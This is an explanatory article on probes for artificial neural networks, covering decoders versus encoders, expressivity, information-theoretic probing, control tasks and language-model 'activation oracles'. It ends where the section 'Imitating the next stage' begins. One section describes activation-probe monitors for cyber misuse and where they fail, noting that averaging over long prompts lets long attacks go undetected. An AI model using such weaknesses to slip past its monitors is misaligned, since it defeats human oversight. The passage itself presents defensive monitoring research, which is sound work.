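# Probes for artificial neural networks borrowed from neuroscience: choosing their direction and expressivity

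## What a probe is and where it came from

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal activity of an artificial neural network to find out how that activity relates to some property of the input. The property is one that people can label without looking inside the network, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, who is speaking in a recording, or where an object is in a picture. Fitting the probe does not change the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI systems, counts probes among the most widely used tools for analysing networks. Neuroscientists had been fitting the same kind of model to brain recordings for more than a decade before machine-learning researchers began using probes around 2016, and had already encountered several of the problems that later arose in work on networks.

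*Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) defines a probe using a mapping, F, between X and Y. X is the set of activations that the inputs produce in the network, and Y is the set of features of interest, which the researcher defines independently of the network. A probe is a supervised model, meaning it learns from labelled examples, and fitting it means searching for the best F within any limits the researcher places on F's form. The definition does not specify which way F runs (the probe's mapping direction) or how complicated F may be (its expressivity).

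### One data set, two probes

Grammatical number in English is a convenient example because it has two values and few borderline cases. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, splits a sentence into words or parts of words, turns each into a list of 768 numbers, and then revises every list twelve times, using the rest of the sentence. Each round of revision is a layer, the numbers it produces are the layer's activations, and each position in the list is a unit. To probe for grammatical number, a researcher picks a layer, runs thousands of sentences through the network, and saves the 768 activations for each noun. These lists are X, and Y is each noun's correct label, singular or plural.

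A decoder predicts features from activations, so it runs from X to Y. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, fitted decoders of this form to BERT:

p(singular) = σ(θ·x + b)

Here x is the word's 768 activations, θ is a list of 768 weights, θ·x is the sum of each activation times its weight, b is a constant, and σ maps the result into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers usually score a decoder by the share of labels it predicts correctly. Lasri and colleagues also measured the share of the uncertainty about grammatical number that the decoder removes, and found it close to 100% for nouns and verbs in every layer. When they replaced the verb with a blank, this score was zero at the input, because a blank has no information there about the missing verb's number. The score rose layer by layer, and by the middle of the network the decoder removed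 nearly all the uncertainty.

An encoder runs from Y to X. It receives the label and has to predict the activations. (The word has nothing to do with the encoder half of an autoencoder or of a transformer, the family of networks to which BERT belongs.) The usual score is explained variance, or R²:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the average)

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and an R² of 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A bad probe can score below 0 on data it was not trained on. R² can also score decoders when the feature is a quantity rather than a category.

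The two probes can give quite different results on the same data. Suppose a layer has two units, A and B, and a researcher has already fitted both probes to other nouns. The decoder has a weight of −1 on unit A, a weight of 0 on unit B and a constant of 3. The encoder has learned one prediction per unit for singular nouns and another for plural ones.

| Noun | Unit A | Unit B | Decoder's p(singular) | Encoder's prediction for A | Encoder's prediction for B |
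|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| river | 1 | 2 | 0.88 | 1.5 | 3 |
| lamp | 2 | 4 | 0.73 | 1.5 | 3 |
| rivers | 4 | 3 | 0.27 | 4.5 | 4 |
| lamps | 5 | 5 | 0.12 | 4.5 | 4 |

The decoder gets all four nouns right. For the encoder, the squared errors on unit A add up to 1 and the squared deviations from that unit's average add up to 10, so R² is 0.9. On unit B the sums are 4 and 5, and R² is only 0.2, because unit B varies mostly with which noun it is. Over both units together, number explains two thirds of the variance. In a layer of 768 units, that share could drop to a percent or two while the decoder was still right every time. Ivanova and colleagues similarly explain that a decoder's score reflects whether Y can be predicted from X, regardless of what else makes X vary, while an encoder's score reflects how much of the variation in X comes from Y.

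An encoder given a single two-valued label can only predict two averages per unit, so in practice researchers give it many features at once. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) predicted BERT's activations from each word's part of speech, its position in the sentence and syntax tree, and a list of numbers representing its form and meaning. They report 1 − R², the share of variance that the features leave unexplained.

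### Fitting the mapping

The decoder of Lasri and colleagues is a linear probe because, apart from the final squeeze, it only adds up weighted activations. Some features cannot be detected this way. If singular nouns produced the activation pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1), and plural nouns produced (0, 1) and (1, 0), no choice of two weights and a threshold would separate them. A multilayer probe could separate them because it first computes intermediate quantities and sets the negative ones to zero. For example, if s is the sum of the two activations, then max(0, s) − 2·max(0, s − 1) is 0 for both singular pairs and 1 for both plural pairs.

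Expressivity is the range of mappings a probe can learn, and it grows quickly as layers are added. A linear probe for grammatical number on BERT has 769 parameters. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, also trained probes with one hidden layer of 64 units, which have more than 49,000 parameters when applied to 768 activations. They studied 25 language models and all types of inflection, including number, tense and comparison. Halfway through Llama-3-8B, the linear probe identified the inflection of 97.4% of English test words correctly, which leaves a multilayer probe little room to improve. A poor result from a linear probe is harder to interpret because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out, the information may be missing or the probe may be too simple to find it.

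With hundreds of weights to set, a probe can easily fit chance patterns in its training examples. Li and Subramani, like Shen and colleagues, limit this with ridge regression, which minimizes the sum of the squared errors plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights. For a single activation x and no constant term, the ridge weight is Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy is 20 and Σx² is 10, the weight is 2 without a penalty and 1 with λ = 10. The penalty makes the fit to the training examples slightly worse, but the weights vary less from one training set to the next.

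Even with ridge regression, researchers score a probe on data that was not used to fit it. A linear decoder with 768 weights can fit almost any labelling of 100 nouns, including labels assigned by coin toss, in which case it would be right half the time on new nouns. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, make the same point about brain data, where a decoder can do very well on its training set even if the responses hold no information. Shen and colleagues fitted their probes on 80% of the examples and tested them on the other 20%.

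### Probes for the brain

Much of this practice grew up around functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity. Varoquaux and Thirion (2014), in *How machine learning is shaping cognitive neuroimaging*, call it an indirect and noisy measurement. It averages over a great many neurons and blurs events in time. A scan consists of small blocks of tissue called voxels, and one voxel three millimetres across in the primary visual cortex holds something like 40,000 neurons, according to *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*

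The older way to analyse such scans was to test each voxel separately. Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, instead used a classifier to identify, from the pattern across many voxels, which of ten kinds of object a person was looking at. The classifier needed only 20 seconds of data at a time and worked as well on scans from another session more than a week away as on scans from the same session.

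Kamitani and Tong (2005), in *Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain*, used fMRI to decode the angle of the stripes a person was looking at. This feature seemed too fine for fMRI to pick up. Neurons in the early visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles, but in monkeys the clusters of neurons that share a preferred angle are less than about half a millimetre wide, far smaller than a voxel. Four people viewed stripes at eight angles, 22.5° apart, in 16-second blocks. The decoder took the average responses of 400 voxels in the first two visual areas, computed one weighted sum for each angle, and chose the angle with the largest sum. Single voxels barely distinguished the angles. On blocks not used to fit it, the decoder had a root-mean-square error of 17.9° for the best subject and 31.2° for the worst, compared with about 53° for guessing. Kamitani and Tong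 proposed that each voxel happens to contain slightly more of some clusters than of others, so that many weak biases add up to a clear signal.

One of their control tests is relevant to expressivity. Linear decoders did poorly when given the pixels of the striped images instead of the brain scans, because the stripes shifted position from one image to the next and no weighted sum of pixels picks out an angle. When they first passed the images through filters resembling neurons of the visual cortex, linear decoding worked. The pixels fully determine the angle, so a sufficiently powerful decoder would have found it there too, and the contrast between image and cortex would have disappeared.

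Other groups built encoders. Kay, Naselaris and colleagues (2008), in *Identifying natural images from human brain activity*, scanned two people while they looked at 1,750 photographs, and fitted a separate model to each voxel. The features came from a bank of filters, each of which measures how much striped texture of a certain angle and fineness there is at a certain place in the picture. Kay and colleagues then used these encoders to read brain activity, by identifying which of 120 new photographs a person was looking at. The models predicted a pattern of voxel responses for each photograph, and Kay and colleagues picked the photograph whose predicted pattern correlated best with the measured one. They picked the right photograph 110 times out of 120 for one person and 86 for the other; chance is one in 120.

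They used the same set-up to compare descriptions of the image. They fitted a second model that used only which part of the picture each voxel responds to, leaving out angle and fineness. They extrapolated that accuracy would fall to 10% with about 126,000 candidate photographs for this reduced model, and with about three billion for the full model.

Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, did something similar for words. They described each of 60 nouns by how often it occurs with each of 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "hear", in a trillion-word collection of text. They predicted each voxel's response to a noun as a weighted sum of those 25 numbers, with separate weights for each voxel. They fitted the weights on 58 nouns, then used the predictions to match the other two, such as "celery" and "airplane",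 to their scans. Across nine participants, the matches were right 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy was still 70% when they also removed every noun of the same kind as the two test words from the training set.

### The move to artificial networks

Ivanova and colleagues credit several groups with bringing probes to artificial networks in 2016. Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik, and separately Adi and colleagues, trained classifiers on sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent whole sentences in a network. Gelderloos and Chrupała studied a network that learned language from pictures, and Alain and Bengio compared the layers of image-recognition networks. All of them used decoders, probably in part because machine learning researchers already trained classifiers routinely and needed no new tools.

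Researchers continued to treat probes as decoders. In 2021 Ivanova and colleagues wrote that nearly all probes of artificial networks were decoders. When Shen and colleagues published an encoder for language and speech models in May 2026, they first had to argue that the word "probe" need not mean a decoder. In November 2026 *Understanding AI from the Inside* still defined a probe as a classifier that predicts a property from activations.

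Neuroscientists still use both kinds. *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) describes how researchers who study language in the brain moved from encoders built on hand-chosen features to encoders built on the activations of language models. In that work, a network's activations serve as Y and the brain is X. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Encoding and Decoding at Scale*, trained one large model to predict the behaviour of mice from their neural activity and the reverse. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) list decoding and encoding models among the neuroscience methods that researchers on artificial networks should adopt.

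### What is different about a network

A network is far easier to record than a brain, so some of the neuroscientists' experience does not carry over. The data of Zhang and colleagues come from ten laboratories and contain 27,380 neurons from 83 mice, or about 330 per animal. In BERT, a researcher can save every activation of every layer, 9,216 for each word or part of a word, for as many sentences as fit on the disk. Kamitani and Tong had at most 192 blocks per person to fit and test their decoder on, whereas Shen and colleagues had about 180,000 examples for BERT.

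Brain recordings are also noisy. Kay and colleagues got their 92% for the better subject by averaging the responses to 13 showings of each photograph, and with a single showing the figure was 51%. A network in normal use gives the same activations every time it receives the same input, apart from rounding. This removes a source of error, but it also means that a decoder can't be usefully tested on repeated inputs. In a brain study, success on new scans of the same pictures is weak evidence that a decoder works. Repeating an input to a network only reproduces the training data, so the held-out examples have to be new inputs. Even without measurement noise, the activations vary for reasons other than the grammatical number being decoded, because the nouns also differ in meaning, length and position in the sentence.

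The largest difference is in what researchers can change. Neuroscientists can stimulate brain tissue or study patients with injuries, but Ivanova and colleagues note that such manipulations are typically less precise than those possible in a network. Lasri and colleagues altered BERT's activations by a formula. Given a decoder's weights θ, they replaced each x with

x′ = x − θ(θ·x)/‖θ‖²

which removes exactly the part of x that the decoder responds to and leaves the rest alone. In the made-up layer above, this sets unit A to zero for every noun and does not touch unit B. They repeated the step with newly fitted decoders until no linear decoder could recover number, and then let the network carry on from the altered activations to see whether it still chose the right verb form. No experiment on a living brain comes close to that.

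Anyone who builds a probe has to choose its mapping direction and its expressivity, and researchers disagree about both. Some want the most powerful decoder available because they aim to find whatever information the activations hold. Others keep the decoder simple, usually linear, because a later layer or brain area could plausibly compute a weighted sum. Still others would measure how hard the decoding is instead of limiting the decoder beforehand. Researchers who favour encoders object that even a high decoding score doesn't show how much of a network's activity a feature accounts for. Ivanova and colleagues doubt that there is one right design, so they recommend one for each of five research goals. Researchers disagree partly because their aims differ and partly over questions that evidence can settle: whether accurate linear decoding shows how a network organises its activations, whether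 a decoder's weights show which activations carry the feature, and whether the network uses what the probe finds.

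## The case for the most powerful decoder

When probes of language models first became common, most researchers preferred simple decoders because they feared that a complex one would learn the task on its own and reveal little about the activations. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argued instead for using whichever decoder predicts the feature best, however complex it is. They based this argument on defining probing as estimating how much information a network's activations carry about a feature, a quantity known in information theory as mutual information.

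### Probing as an estimate of information

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. Before anyone looks at the activations, the uncertainty about a feature Y is its entropy,

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

where p(y) is how often each value of the feature occurs. If half of all nouns are singular and half are plural, H(Y) is 1 bit. H(Y|X) stands for the average uncertainty left to someone who knows the activations X, and mutual information is the difference between the two:

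I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Nobody can calculate H(Y|X) directly, because that would require knowing the true probability of each label for every pattern of activations. A decoder estimates these probabilities as q(y|x). Its loss, the cross-entropy, is the average of −log₂ q(y|x) for the correct label.

Suppose that 90% of the nouns with a certain pattern of activations are singular. The uncertainty left for that pattern is 0.47 bits, and a decoder that puts the probability of "singular" at 0.9 has a loss of exactly 0.47 bits. A decoder that puts it at 0.7 has a loss of 0.64 bits, and every other wrong estimate also costs more than 0.47. The excess is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and it is never negative. A decoder's expected loss is therefore H(Y|X) plus an amount that is zero or more, which gives

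I(X;Y) ≥ H(Y) − (the decoder's cross-entropy)

A balanced two-valued label has 1 bit of entropy, so if a decoder predicts it from the activations with a loss of 0.4 bits, the activations hold at least 0.6 bits about the label. If a larger decoder lowers the loss to 0.25 bits, this lower bound rises to 0.75 bits. Both bounds are correct, but the second is closer to the true amount. Since a weak decoder can only underestimate the information, Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the best decoder is the one with the lowest loss.

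The loss must be measured on new examples, or the formula would count information the decoder has memorised as information in the activations. Under this condition, Pimentel and colleagues see no difference between a decoder that learns a task and activations that encode the relevant structure. If a decoder given only activations predicts the labels of new words, the information must have been in the activations. For the same reason, they reject choosing probes by control tasks, which test how well a probe can learn random labels.

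### No layer holds more than the input

The same theory has an awkward consequence. According to the data processing inequality, no calculation can add information: for any function f,

I(f(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y)

In a network like BERT, each layer is a function of the layer before it, so information about a feature cannot increase from one layer to the next. If there is no limit on a decoder's complexity, any decoder for the twelfth layer can be turned into an equally good decoder for the input by putting BERT's twelve layers in front of it.

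Pimentel and colleagues also show that the activations lose no information about the sentence. There are infinitely many sentences, but they can be numbered one after another, while the possible activations form a continuum. Ignoring rounding, two different sentences are therefore vanishingly unlikely to produce exactly the same activations. In principle, the sentence can be recovered from the activations, so both hold the same information about grammar. A perfect decoder would score the same on every layer of BERT as on the raw text.

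The inequality applies to a layer as a whole, so it is consistent with the finding of Lasri and colleagues that information about a missing verb's number builds up from layer to layer in BERT. They decoded only from the position of the blank. The information was in the sentence from the start, mostly at the position of the subject, and the network copied it to the blank. Even a very powerful decoder can track this movement if it is given only one position, although in theory one position soon holds traces of the entire sentence.

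Neuroscientists call their version of the problem "decoding from the retina". Everything a person recognises by sight passes through the retina first, so an unlimited decoder could identify objects from the activity of retinal cells. Ivanova and colleagues point out that this would not mean the retina recognises objects. The argument applies slightly less strictly to the brain than to BERT, because it assumes that each stage receives all its information from the one before. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that the visual areas of the cortex have about a third of all possible connections between them, so signals can bypass an area, and a later area may hold information that the bypassed one lacks.

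Pimentel and colleagues accept that a perfect probe "provides insights about language and not about the actual representations". To find out what such insights would look like, they compared BERT's activations with a version stripped of context, which kept only the identity of each word. They call the difference in information the gain. It measures how much information the rest of the sentence adds about a word's grammatical role, beyond what the word itself provides.

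They estimated the gain for eleven languages with multilingual BERT. For each estimate, they trained 50 multilayer decoders with different settings and kept the one that did best on separate validation data. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. The decoder for BERT's activations left 0.23 bits, and the decoder for fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every context, left 0.39. The gain was only 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the total, because most English words nearly always belong to the same part of speech. The grammatical relation between two words depends more on context, and the gain for it in English was 12%, the largest of any language tested.

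In six of the eleven languages, however, the estimated gain for part of speech was negative. In Turkish, the decoder left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT's activations and 0.23 with fastText. The true gain cannot be negative, because BERT's activations determine the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data, which kept their decoders from learning the best mapping. Even with a deep decoder, chosen from 50, the result therefore depended on both how much information there was and how hard it was to learn to extract it. The researchers suggest that later work should study this ease of extraction, which others have tried to measure by description length. They also warn that the number of layers in a probe is not an adequate measure, since a single hidden layer can represent almost any function if it has enough units.

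The bound is mathematically correct, and choosing the best decoder is good advice for anyone who wants to know how much information is present. For a whole layer of a network, however, that amount is already known from theory, so the advice is more useful to people who want the prediction itself.

### When prediction is the aim

Ivanova and colleagues use work such as identifying a disease from a brain scan as their example of a goal that suits a decoder of unlimited expressivity. Researchers have tried, for instance, to classify the stages of Alzheimer's disease from fMRI and to predict behavioural traits. A more accurate decoder is better for these purposes, as long as it stays accurate for new patients, because a doctor can use a pattern to identify a disease whether or not any part of the brain reads that pattern out.

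Companies that run language models also want to notice when someone is using a model to plan a cyberattack. One way is to have a second language model read every conversation, but this can double the cost if the second model is as capable as the first. A probe costs much less because, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) explains, it reuses activations that the model has already computed. The main complication is that a conversation may contain many thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), each with its own activations, so the detector also needs a rule for combining them into one score.

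In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared many such detectors on Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's language models. They trained most of these only on short inputs, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much, then tested them on several kinds of input, including prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens. Their overall error rate is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

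| Detector | How it combines tokens | Overall error | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Average of all tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Linear | Highest running average | 8.63% | 1.73% | 13.55% |
| Multilayer with attention | Learned weighted average of all tokens | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Multilayer with attention, selected for further tests | Highest weighted average of any ten tokens in a row | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
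| Multilayer with 20 separate scores | Highest token for each score | 38.14% | 0.0% | 82.14% |

The selected detector made less than half as many weighted errors as the plain linear one. Its error rate was close to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which was 2.04% when Kramár and colleagues prompted the model to classify the same inputs. Prompting the model cost more than 10,000 times as much as running the detector.

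These results support complex detectors, but the detectors also differed in how they combined tokens. The plain linear detector missed nearly all long attacks because averaging dilutes them. A harmful request of 100 tokens, each scoring 10, raises the average of a 900,000-token prompt by only about 0.001. The multilayer detector that averaged over all tokens had much the same problem, while the linear one that used the highest running average missed very few attacks but raised far more false alarms. The most error-prone detector in the table, also multilayer, flagged 82% of harmless long inputs. Because Kramár and colleagues changed the mapping and the way of combining tokens together, the gap between 6.18% and 2.64% does not show how much a nonlinear mapping contributes by itself.

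A newer comparison suggests that more complex detectors help mainly when there is plenty of training data. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a detector with about 350,000 parameters for Beam, a language model from Reflection AI. The detector is recurrent, meaning that it updates a running summary of the conversation at each token. They divided long conversations into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless. After training on 10,000 chunks, the recurrent detector and a multilayer one that scored every token separately identified harmful chunks about equally well. With more data, the recurrent detector outperformed the multilayer one, and it was still improving at around a million chunks.

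With an alarm threshold that flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in the validation data, the recurrent detector found 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text. The detector had an advantage because it was trained on labels produced by the same procedure as the test labels, whereas Kimi K3 received only a written policy. On a separate set of short, isolated requests, the detector at the same settings caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, compared with 75.5% for Kimi K3, and raised about twice as many false alarms.

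### How far a decoder generalises

Detectors have to work on inputs their builders have not seen, and the results above depend heavily on how much the test inputs differ from the training inputs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas distinguish several levels of generalisation and argue that claims about a decoder should not go beyond the level at which it has passed a test.

Their example is a linear decoder that learns to tell a picture of a cat from a picture of a dog using brain activity. At the lowest level, researchers test it on new measurements of the brain's response to the same two pictures. Success shows that the two pictures produce different activity, but this is true even in the retina, so it is almost no evidence that the activity distinguishes cats from dogs in general. Adding pictures does not help if the same ones appear in training and testing, because a decoder with one weight per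 voxel can learn many individual pictures.

The next level tests the decoder on new pictures from the same population, such as photographs of other cats and dogs. A linear decoder should fail this test on the retina, where the activity patterns for the two animals are too entangled for any weighted sum to separate. If it succeeds on an area of the cortex, that area must represent something cats share that distinguishes them from dogs, though this could still be a simple cue such as ear shape.

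A harder test uses stimuli from another population. Researchers can train the decoder on photographs and test it on artificial images that contain only ears or only eyes, or train it on things people see and test it on things they imagine. Success at this level shows which differences between stimuli the decoder can ignore. For an artificial network, only the two higher levels of testing are useful. The linear detector that missed 99% of long attacks had passed at the middle level, where it missed 13.7% of new short attacks, but failed at the highest.

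Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan tested whether more expressive probes cope better with a change of population in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026). They gathered 6,049 essays by language learners from nine collections in seven languages, each graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They ran the essays through seven language models and fitted five kinds of probe to the activations, three linear and two multilayer. They scored each probe's agreement with the official grades on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance, and large mistakes are penalised more than small ones.

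The probes' average score was 0.587 when the test essays came from the same nine collections as the training essays. It fell to 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection left out of training. A crude baseline that used only essay, sentence and word length scored 0.446 on the first test and 0.336 on the second, so the probes' lead shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

Multilayer probes also did worse on unfamiliar collections of essays. The best score on familiar collections, 0.74, came from a multilayer probe on a model with 8 billion parameters, but the same kind of probe on the same model scored 0.47 on unfamiliar ones. The best score on unfamiliar collections was 0.52, from a linear probe on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan suspect that the probes relied on the language and topic of the essays. For example, beginners in one collection may all have answered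 the same question, so a probe could predict their grade from the topic.

The drop does not contradict the argument of Pimentel and colleagues, but it shows that a high score may mean little. Mutual information is always specific to a population of inputs. If topic and grade are correlated in that population, activations that reveal the topic also carry information about the grade, and the decoder with the lowest loss will use it. A more powerful decoder gives a better estimate for the population that the researcher sampled, but that estimate may not hold for another population.

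### Decoders that answer in words

The most expressive decoders today are language models. In 2024 Pan and colleagues introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions in ordinary English from another model's activations. The same decoder can be asked about any feature, whereas most probes are fitted to just one.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders of this type on a wider range of tasks. An activation oracle, as they call it, starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt contains a question and a row of placeholder tokens. After an early layer, they add a recorded list of activations, v, to the oracle's own activations, h, at each placeholder:

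h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The fraction rescales v to the same length as h. The oracle then processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer. The training set had about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions given to the other model, in others it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest it predicted up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the recorded ones.

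Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracle on 20 models that other researchers had trained to play a guessing game, in which each model gives hints about a secret word but never outputs it. The oracle had never received activations from these models, yet it named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals.

Decoders of this kind have a serious problem that neuroscientists have encountered when trying to reconstruct what a person is looking at from brain activity. The reconstructions look much better if the decoder has a prior, or built-in expectations about what images look like. For instance, it might only be able to produce natural photographs. Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn that fine detail in such a picture is no longer evidence that the brain area holds that detail, because the prior may have added it. A language model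 has a far richer prior, since its weights store many facts about the world.

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested where the decoders' answers come from. It first used questions from earlier evaluations of these decoders, such as which currency a country uses. A LatentQA decoder for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 answered 64% correctly from the activations. The same language model also answered 64% correctly when given the original text and the question instead of the activations.

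They then trained another model to reconstruct the input text from the activations, and gave Llama the questions along with the reconstructed text. Llama was again right 64% of the time, averaged over the six types of question. A decoder could therefore do well on these questions by recovering the name of the country from the activations and supplying the currency from its own memory. As in decoding from the retina, the activations contain the input and the decoder works out the answer.

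To separate the two sources, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and sports, and trained only the model under study on their biographies. The LatentQA decoder, which had not seen the biographies, scored zero on all six attributes. In another test, they trained only the decoder on the biographies. The studied model's activations could not contain the answers, so a decoder that reported only what the activations held would have scored zero. The LatentQA decoder instead answered correctly 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Its average was 27%, slightly more than the 24% it achieved when both models had learned the biographies.

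Oracles can still extract some facts that are neither in the input nor in their own weights, although most of their answers to such questions are wrong. Karvonen and colleagues built their own version of the test with 100 invented people, whose preferences were for real things like pizza and could not be guessed from their names. The prompt contained only the name, and the oracle had not seen the biographies. Accuracy on three open models rose from about 5% without oracle training to about 14% with it, and reached 35% on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5. The secret-word result is further evidence, because the oracle could learn the word only from the activations.

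Users cannot easily tell the right answers from the wrong ones. Karvonen and colleagues did not train their oracles to express uncertainty, and report that the oracles often answer even when their confidence is low. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that, in a test of publicly released oracles on safety tasks, about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also describes a partial remedy, which is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep only the answers on which enough attempts agree. Agreement reduces random errors, but false information stored in the oracle's weights could produce the same wrong answer every time. Detecting that requires a control like the one Li and colleagues used, with facts that only one of the two models could have learned.

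## The case for a simple decoder

A language model used as a decoder can answer from its own weights, and a much smaller decoder can have a similar problem. Because it learns from labelled examples, its score may partly reflect what it learned in training rather than how the network arranges its activations. Researchers restrict decoders to limit this effect. Even if decoders never memorised anything, researchers would still have reason to restrict them, because a linear decoder resembles what the next stage of a brain or network can do with its input, and a decoder of a chosen form can test a hypothesis about how the activations are organised.

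### Learning the task from the labels

*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech decoder that labels "walk" as a verb. The decoder might do this because the activations mark the word as a verb in that sentence, or because they identify the word and the decoder has learned the label it usually had in training. Both methods give high accuracy, but the second needs only the identity of the word. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how easily a decoder can use the second method.

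They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model, and with English sentences in which linguists had given every word one of 45 part-of-speech tags. To build the control task, they drew one tag at random for each distinct word in the vocabulary, keeping each tag about as common as in the real data. They then gave every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. If "dog" draws the tag for adverbs, it counts as an adverb everywhere, in the test sentences as well as the training sentences. Finally, they trained a fresh decoder of the same design on the random tags and compared its accuracy with that of the decoder trained on the real ones:

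selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on control labels

No rule of grammar predicts the random tags. A decoder can get them right only by identifying each word from its activations and remembering the tag, and it has to guess whenever a word did not occur in the training sentences. These are the results for ELMo's first layer:

| Decoder | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
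| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 intermediate sums | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large multilayer decoder was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on the random ones, so its extra expressivity helped almost entirely with memorising. The last two decoders in the table have about 10,700 parameters each and differ only in that the multilayer one sets negative intermediate values to zero. That step raised accuracy on the random tags by almost 17 points, a difference that the parameter counts don't reflect.

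Hewitt and Liang also found that the large multilayer decoder was better than the linear one at telling nouns from adjectives. But it often mislabelled the middle word of "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, a mistake the linear decoder made much less often. They suspect that the multilayer decoder detected a plural ending and a proper noun separately and combined the two itself.

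Simple decoders were less accurate on a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on in the sentence's grammar. A bilinear decoder, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their activations together through a table of weights, was right 89.0% of the time, while a decoder with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. The larger decoder's selectivity was only 1.9, compared with 6.6 for the bilinear one, but Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear decoder cannot extract some of ELMo's information about syntax. For such features they would accept a multilayer decoder, provided that researchers tune it for selectivity. Tuning takes some trial and error, since dropout, the most popular way of restraining decoders at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

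Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear decoders predicted parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they also predicted the random tags better from the first layer, by a wider margin (71.2% against 65.2%). Word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, so its small lead on the real tags could come from that rather than from a better representation of parts of speech.

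This comparison also exposes a weakness of the measure. Hewitt and Liang wrote that only the decoder can learn a control task, yet the same decoder's control score depended on which activations it received. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. It tested a decoder that prompts the language model to produce the label. This decoder scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech tags, only 19.80 points less than on real ones. That would make it the least selective decoder in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. If activations can also help with random labels, a high control score is not due to the decoder alone.

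Pimentel and colleagues objected that the control task is a poor imitation of language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it the same tag every time, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Selectivity also measures only what a decoder could do, so a decoder that can memorise 93% of random tags may still have relied on grammar for the real ones.

A more direct check is to test the decoder on items left out of its training data. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) did this for features of short word sequences. The control decoders then did worse than always guessing the average, so subtracting their scores added no information about the real decoders. The same paper compared scores throughout a language model's training. Control scores barely changed, and for many features selectivity rose and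 fell with the real score. For features that depend more on the sentence than on the word, such as a word's depth in the syntax tree, selectivity was negative because the control labels, which were fixed for each word, were easier to decode than the true labels.

Researchers still used control tasks in late 2026, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* presents them as a baseline for probes. Some researchers now design the control around a specific shortcut they want to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained decoders to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning would lead the model to the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning do so more often, so a decoder could score well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore trained control decoders on labels shuffled among activations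 from the same position. All 50 real decoders beat their controls, on average by 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Excess Separability* (2026), which looks for signs that a model saw test questions during training, also uses as a control the best classifier that anyone can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions.

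### Imitating the next stage

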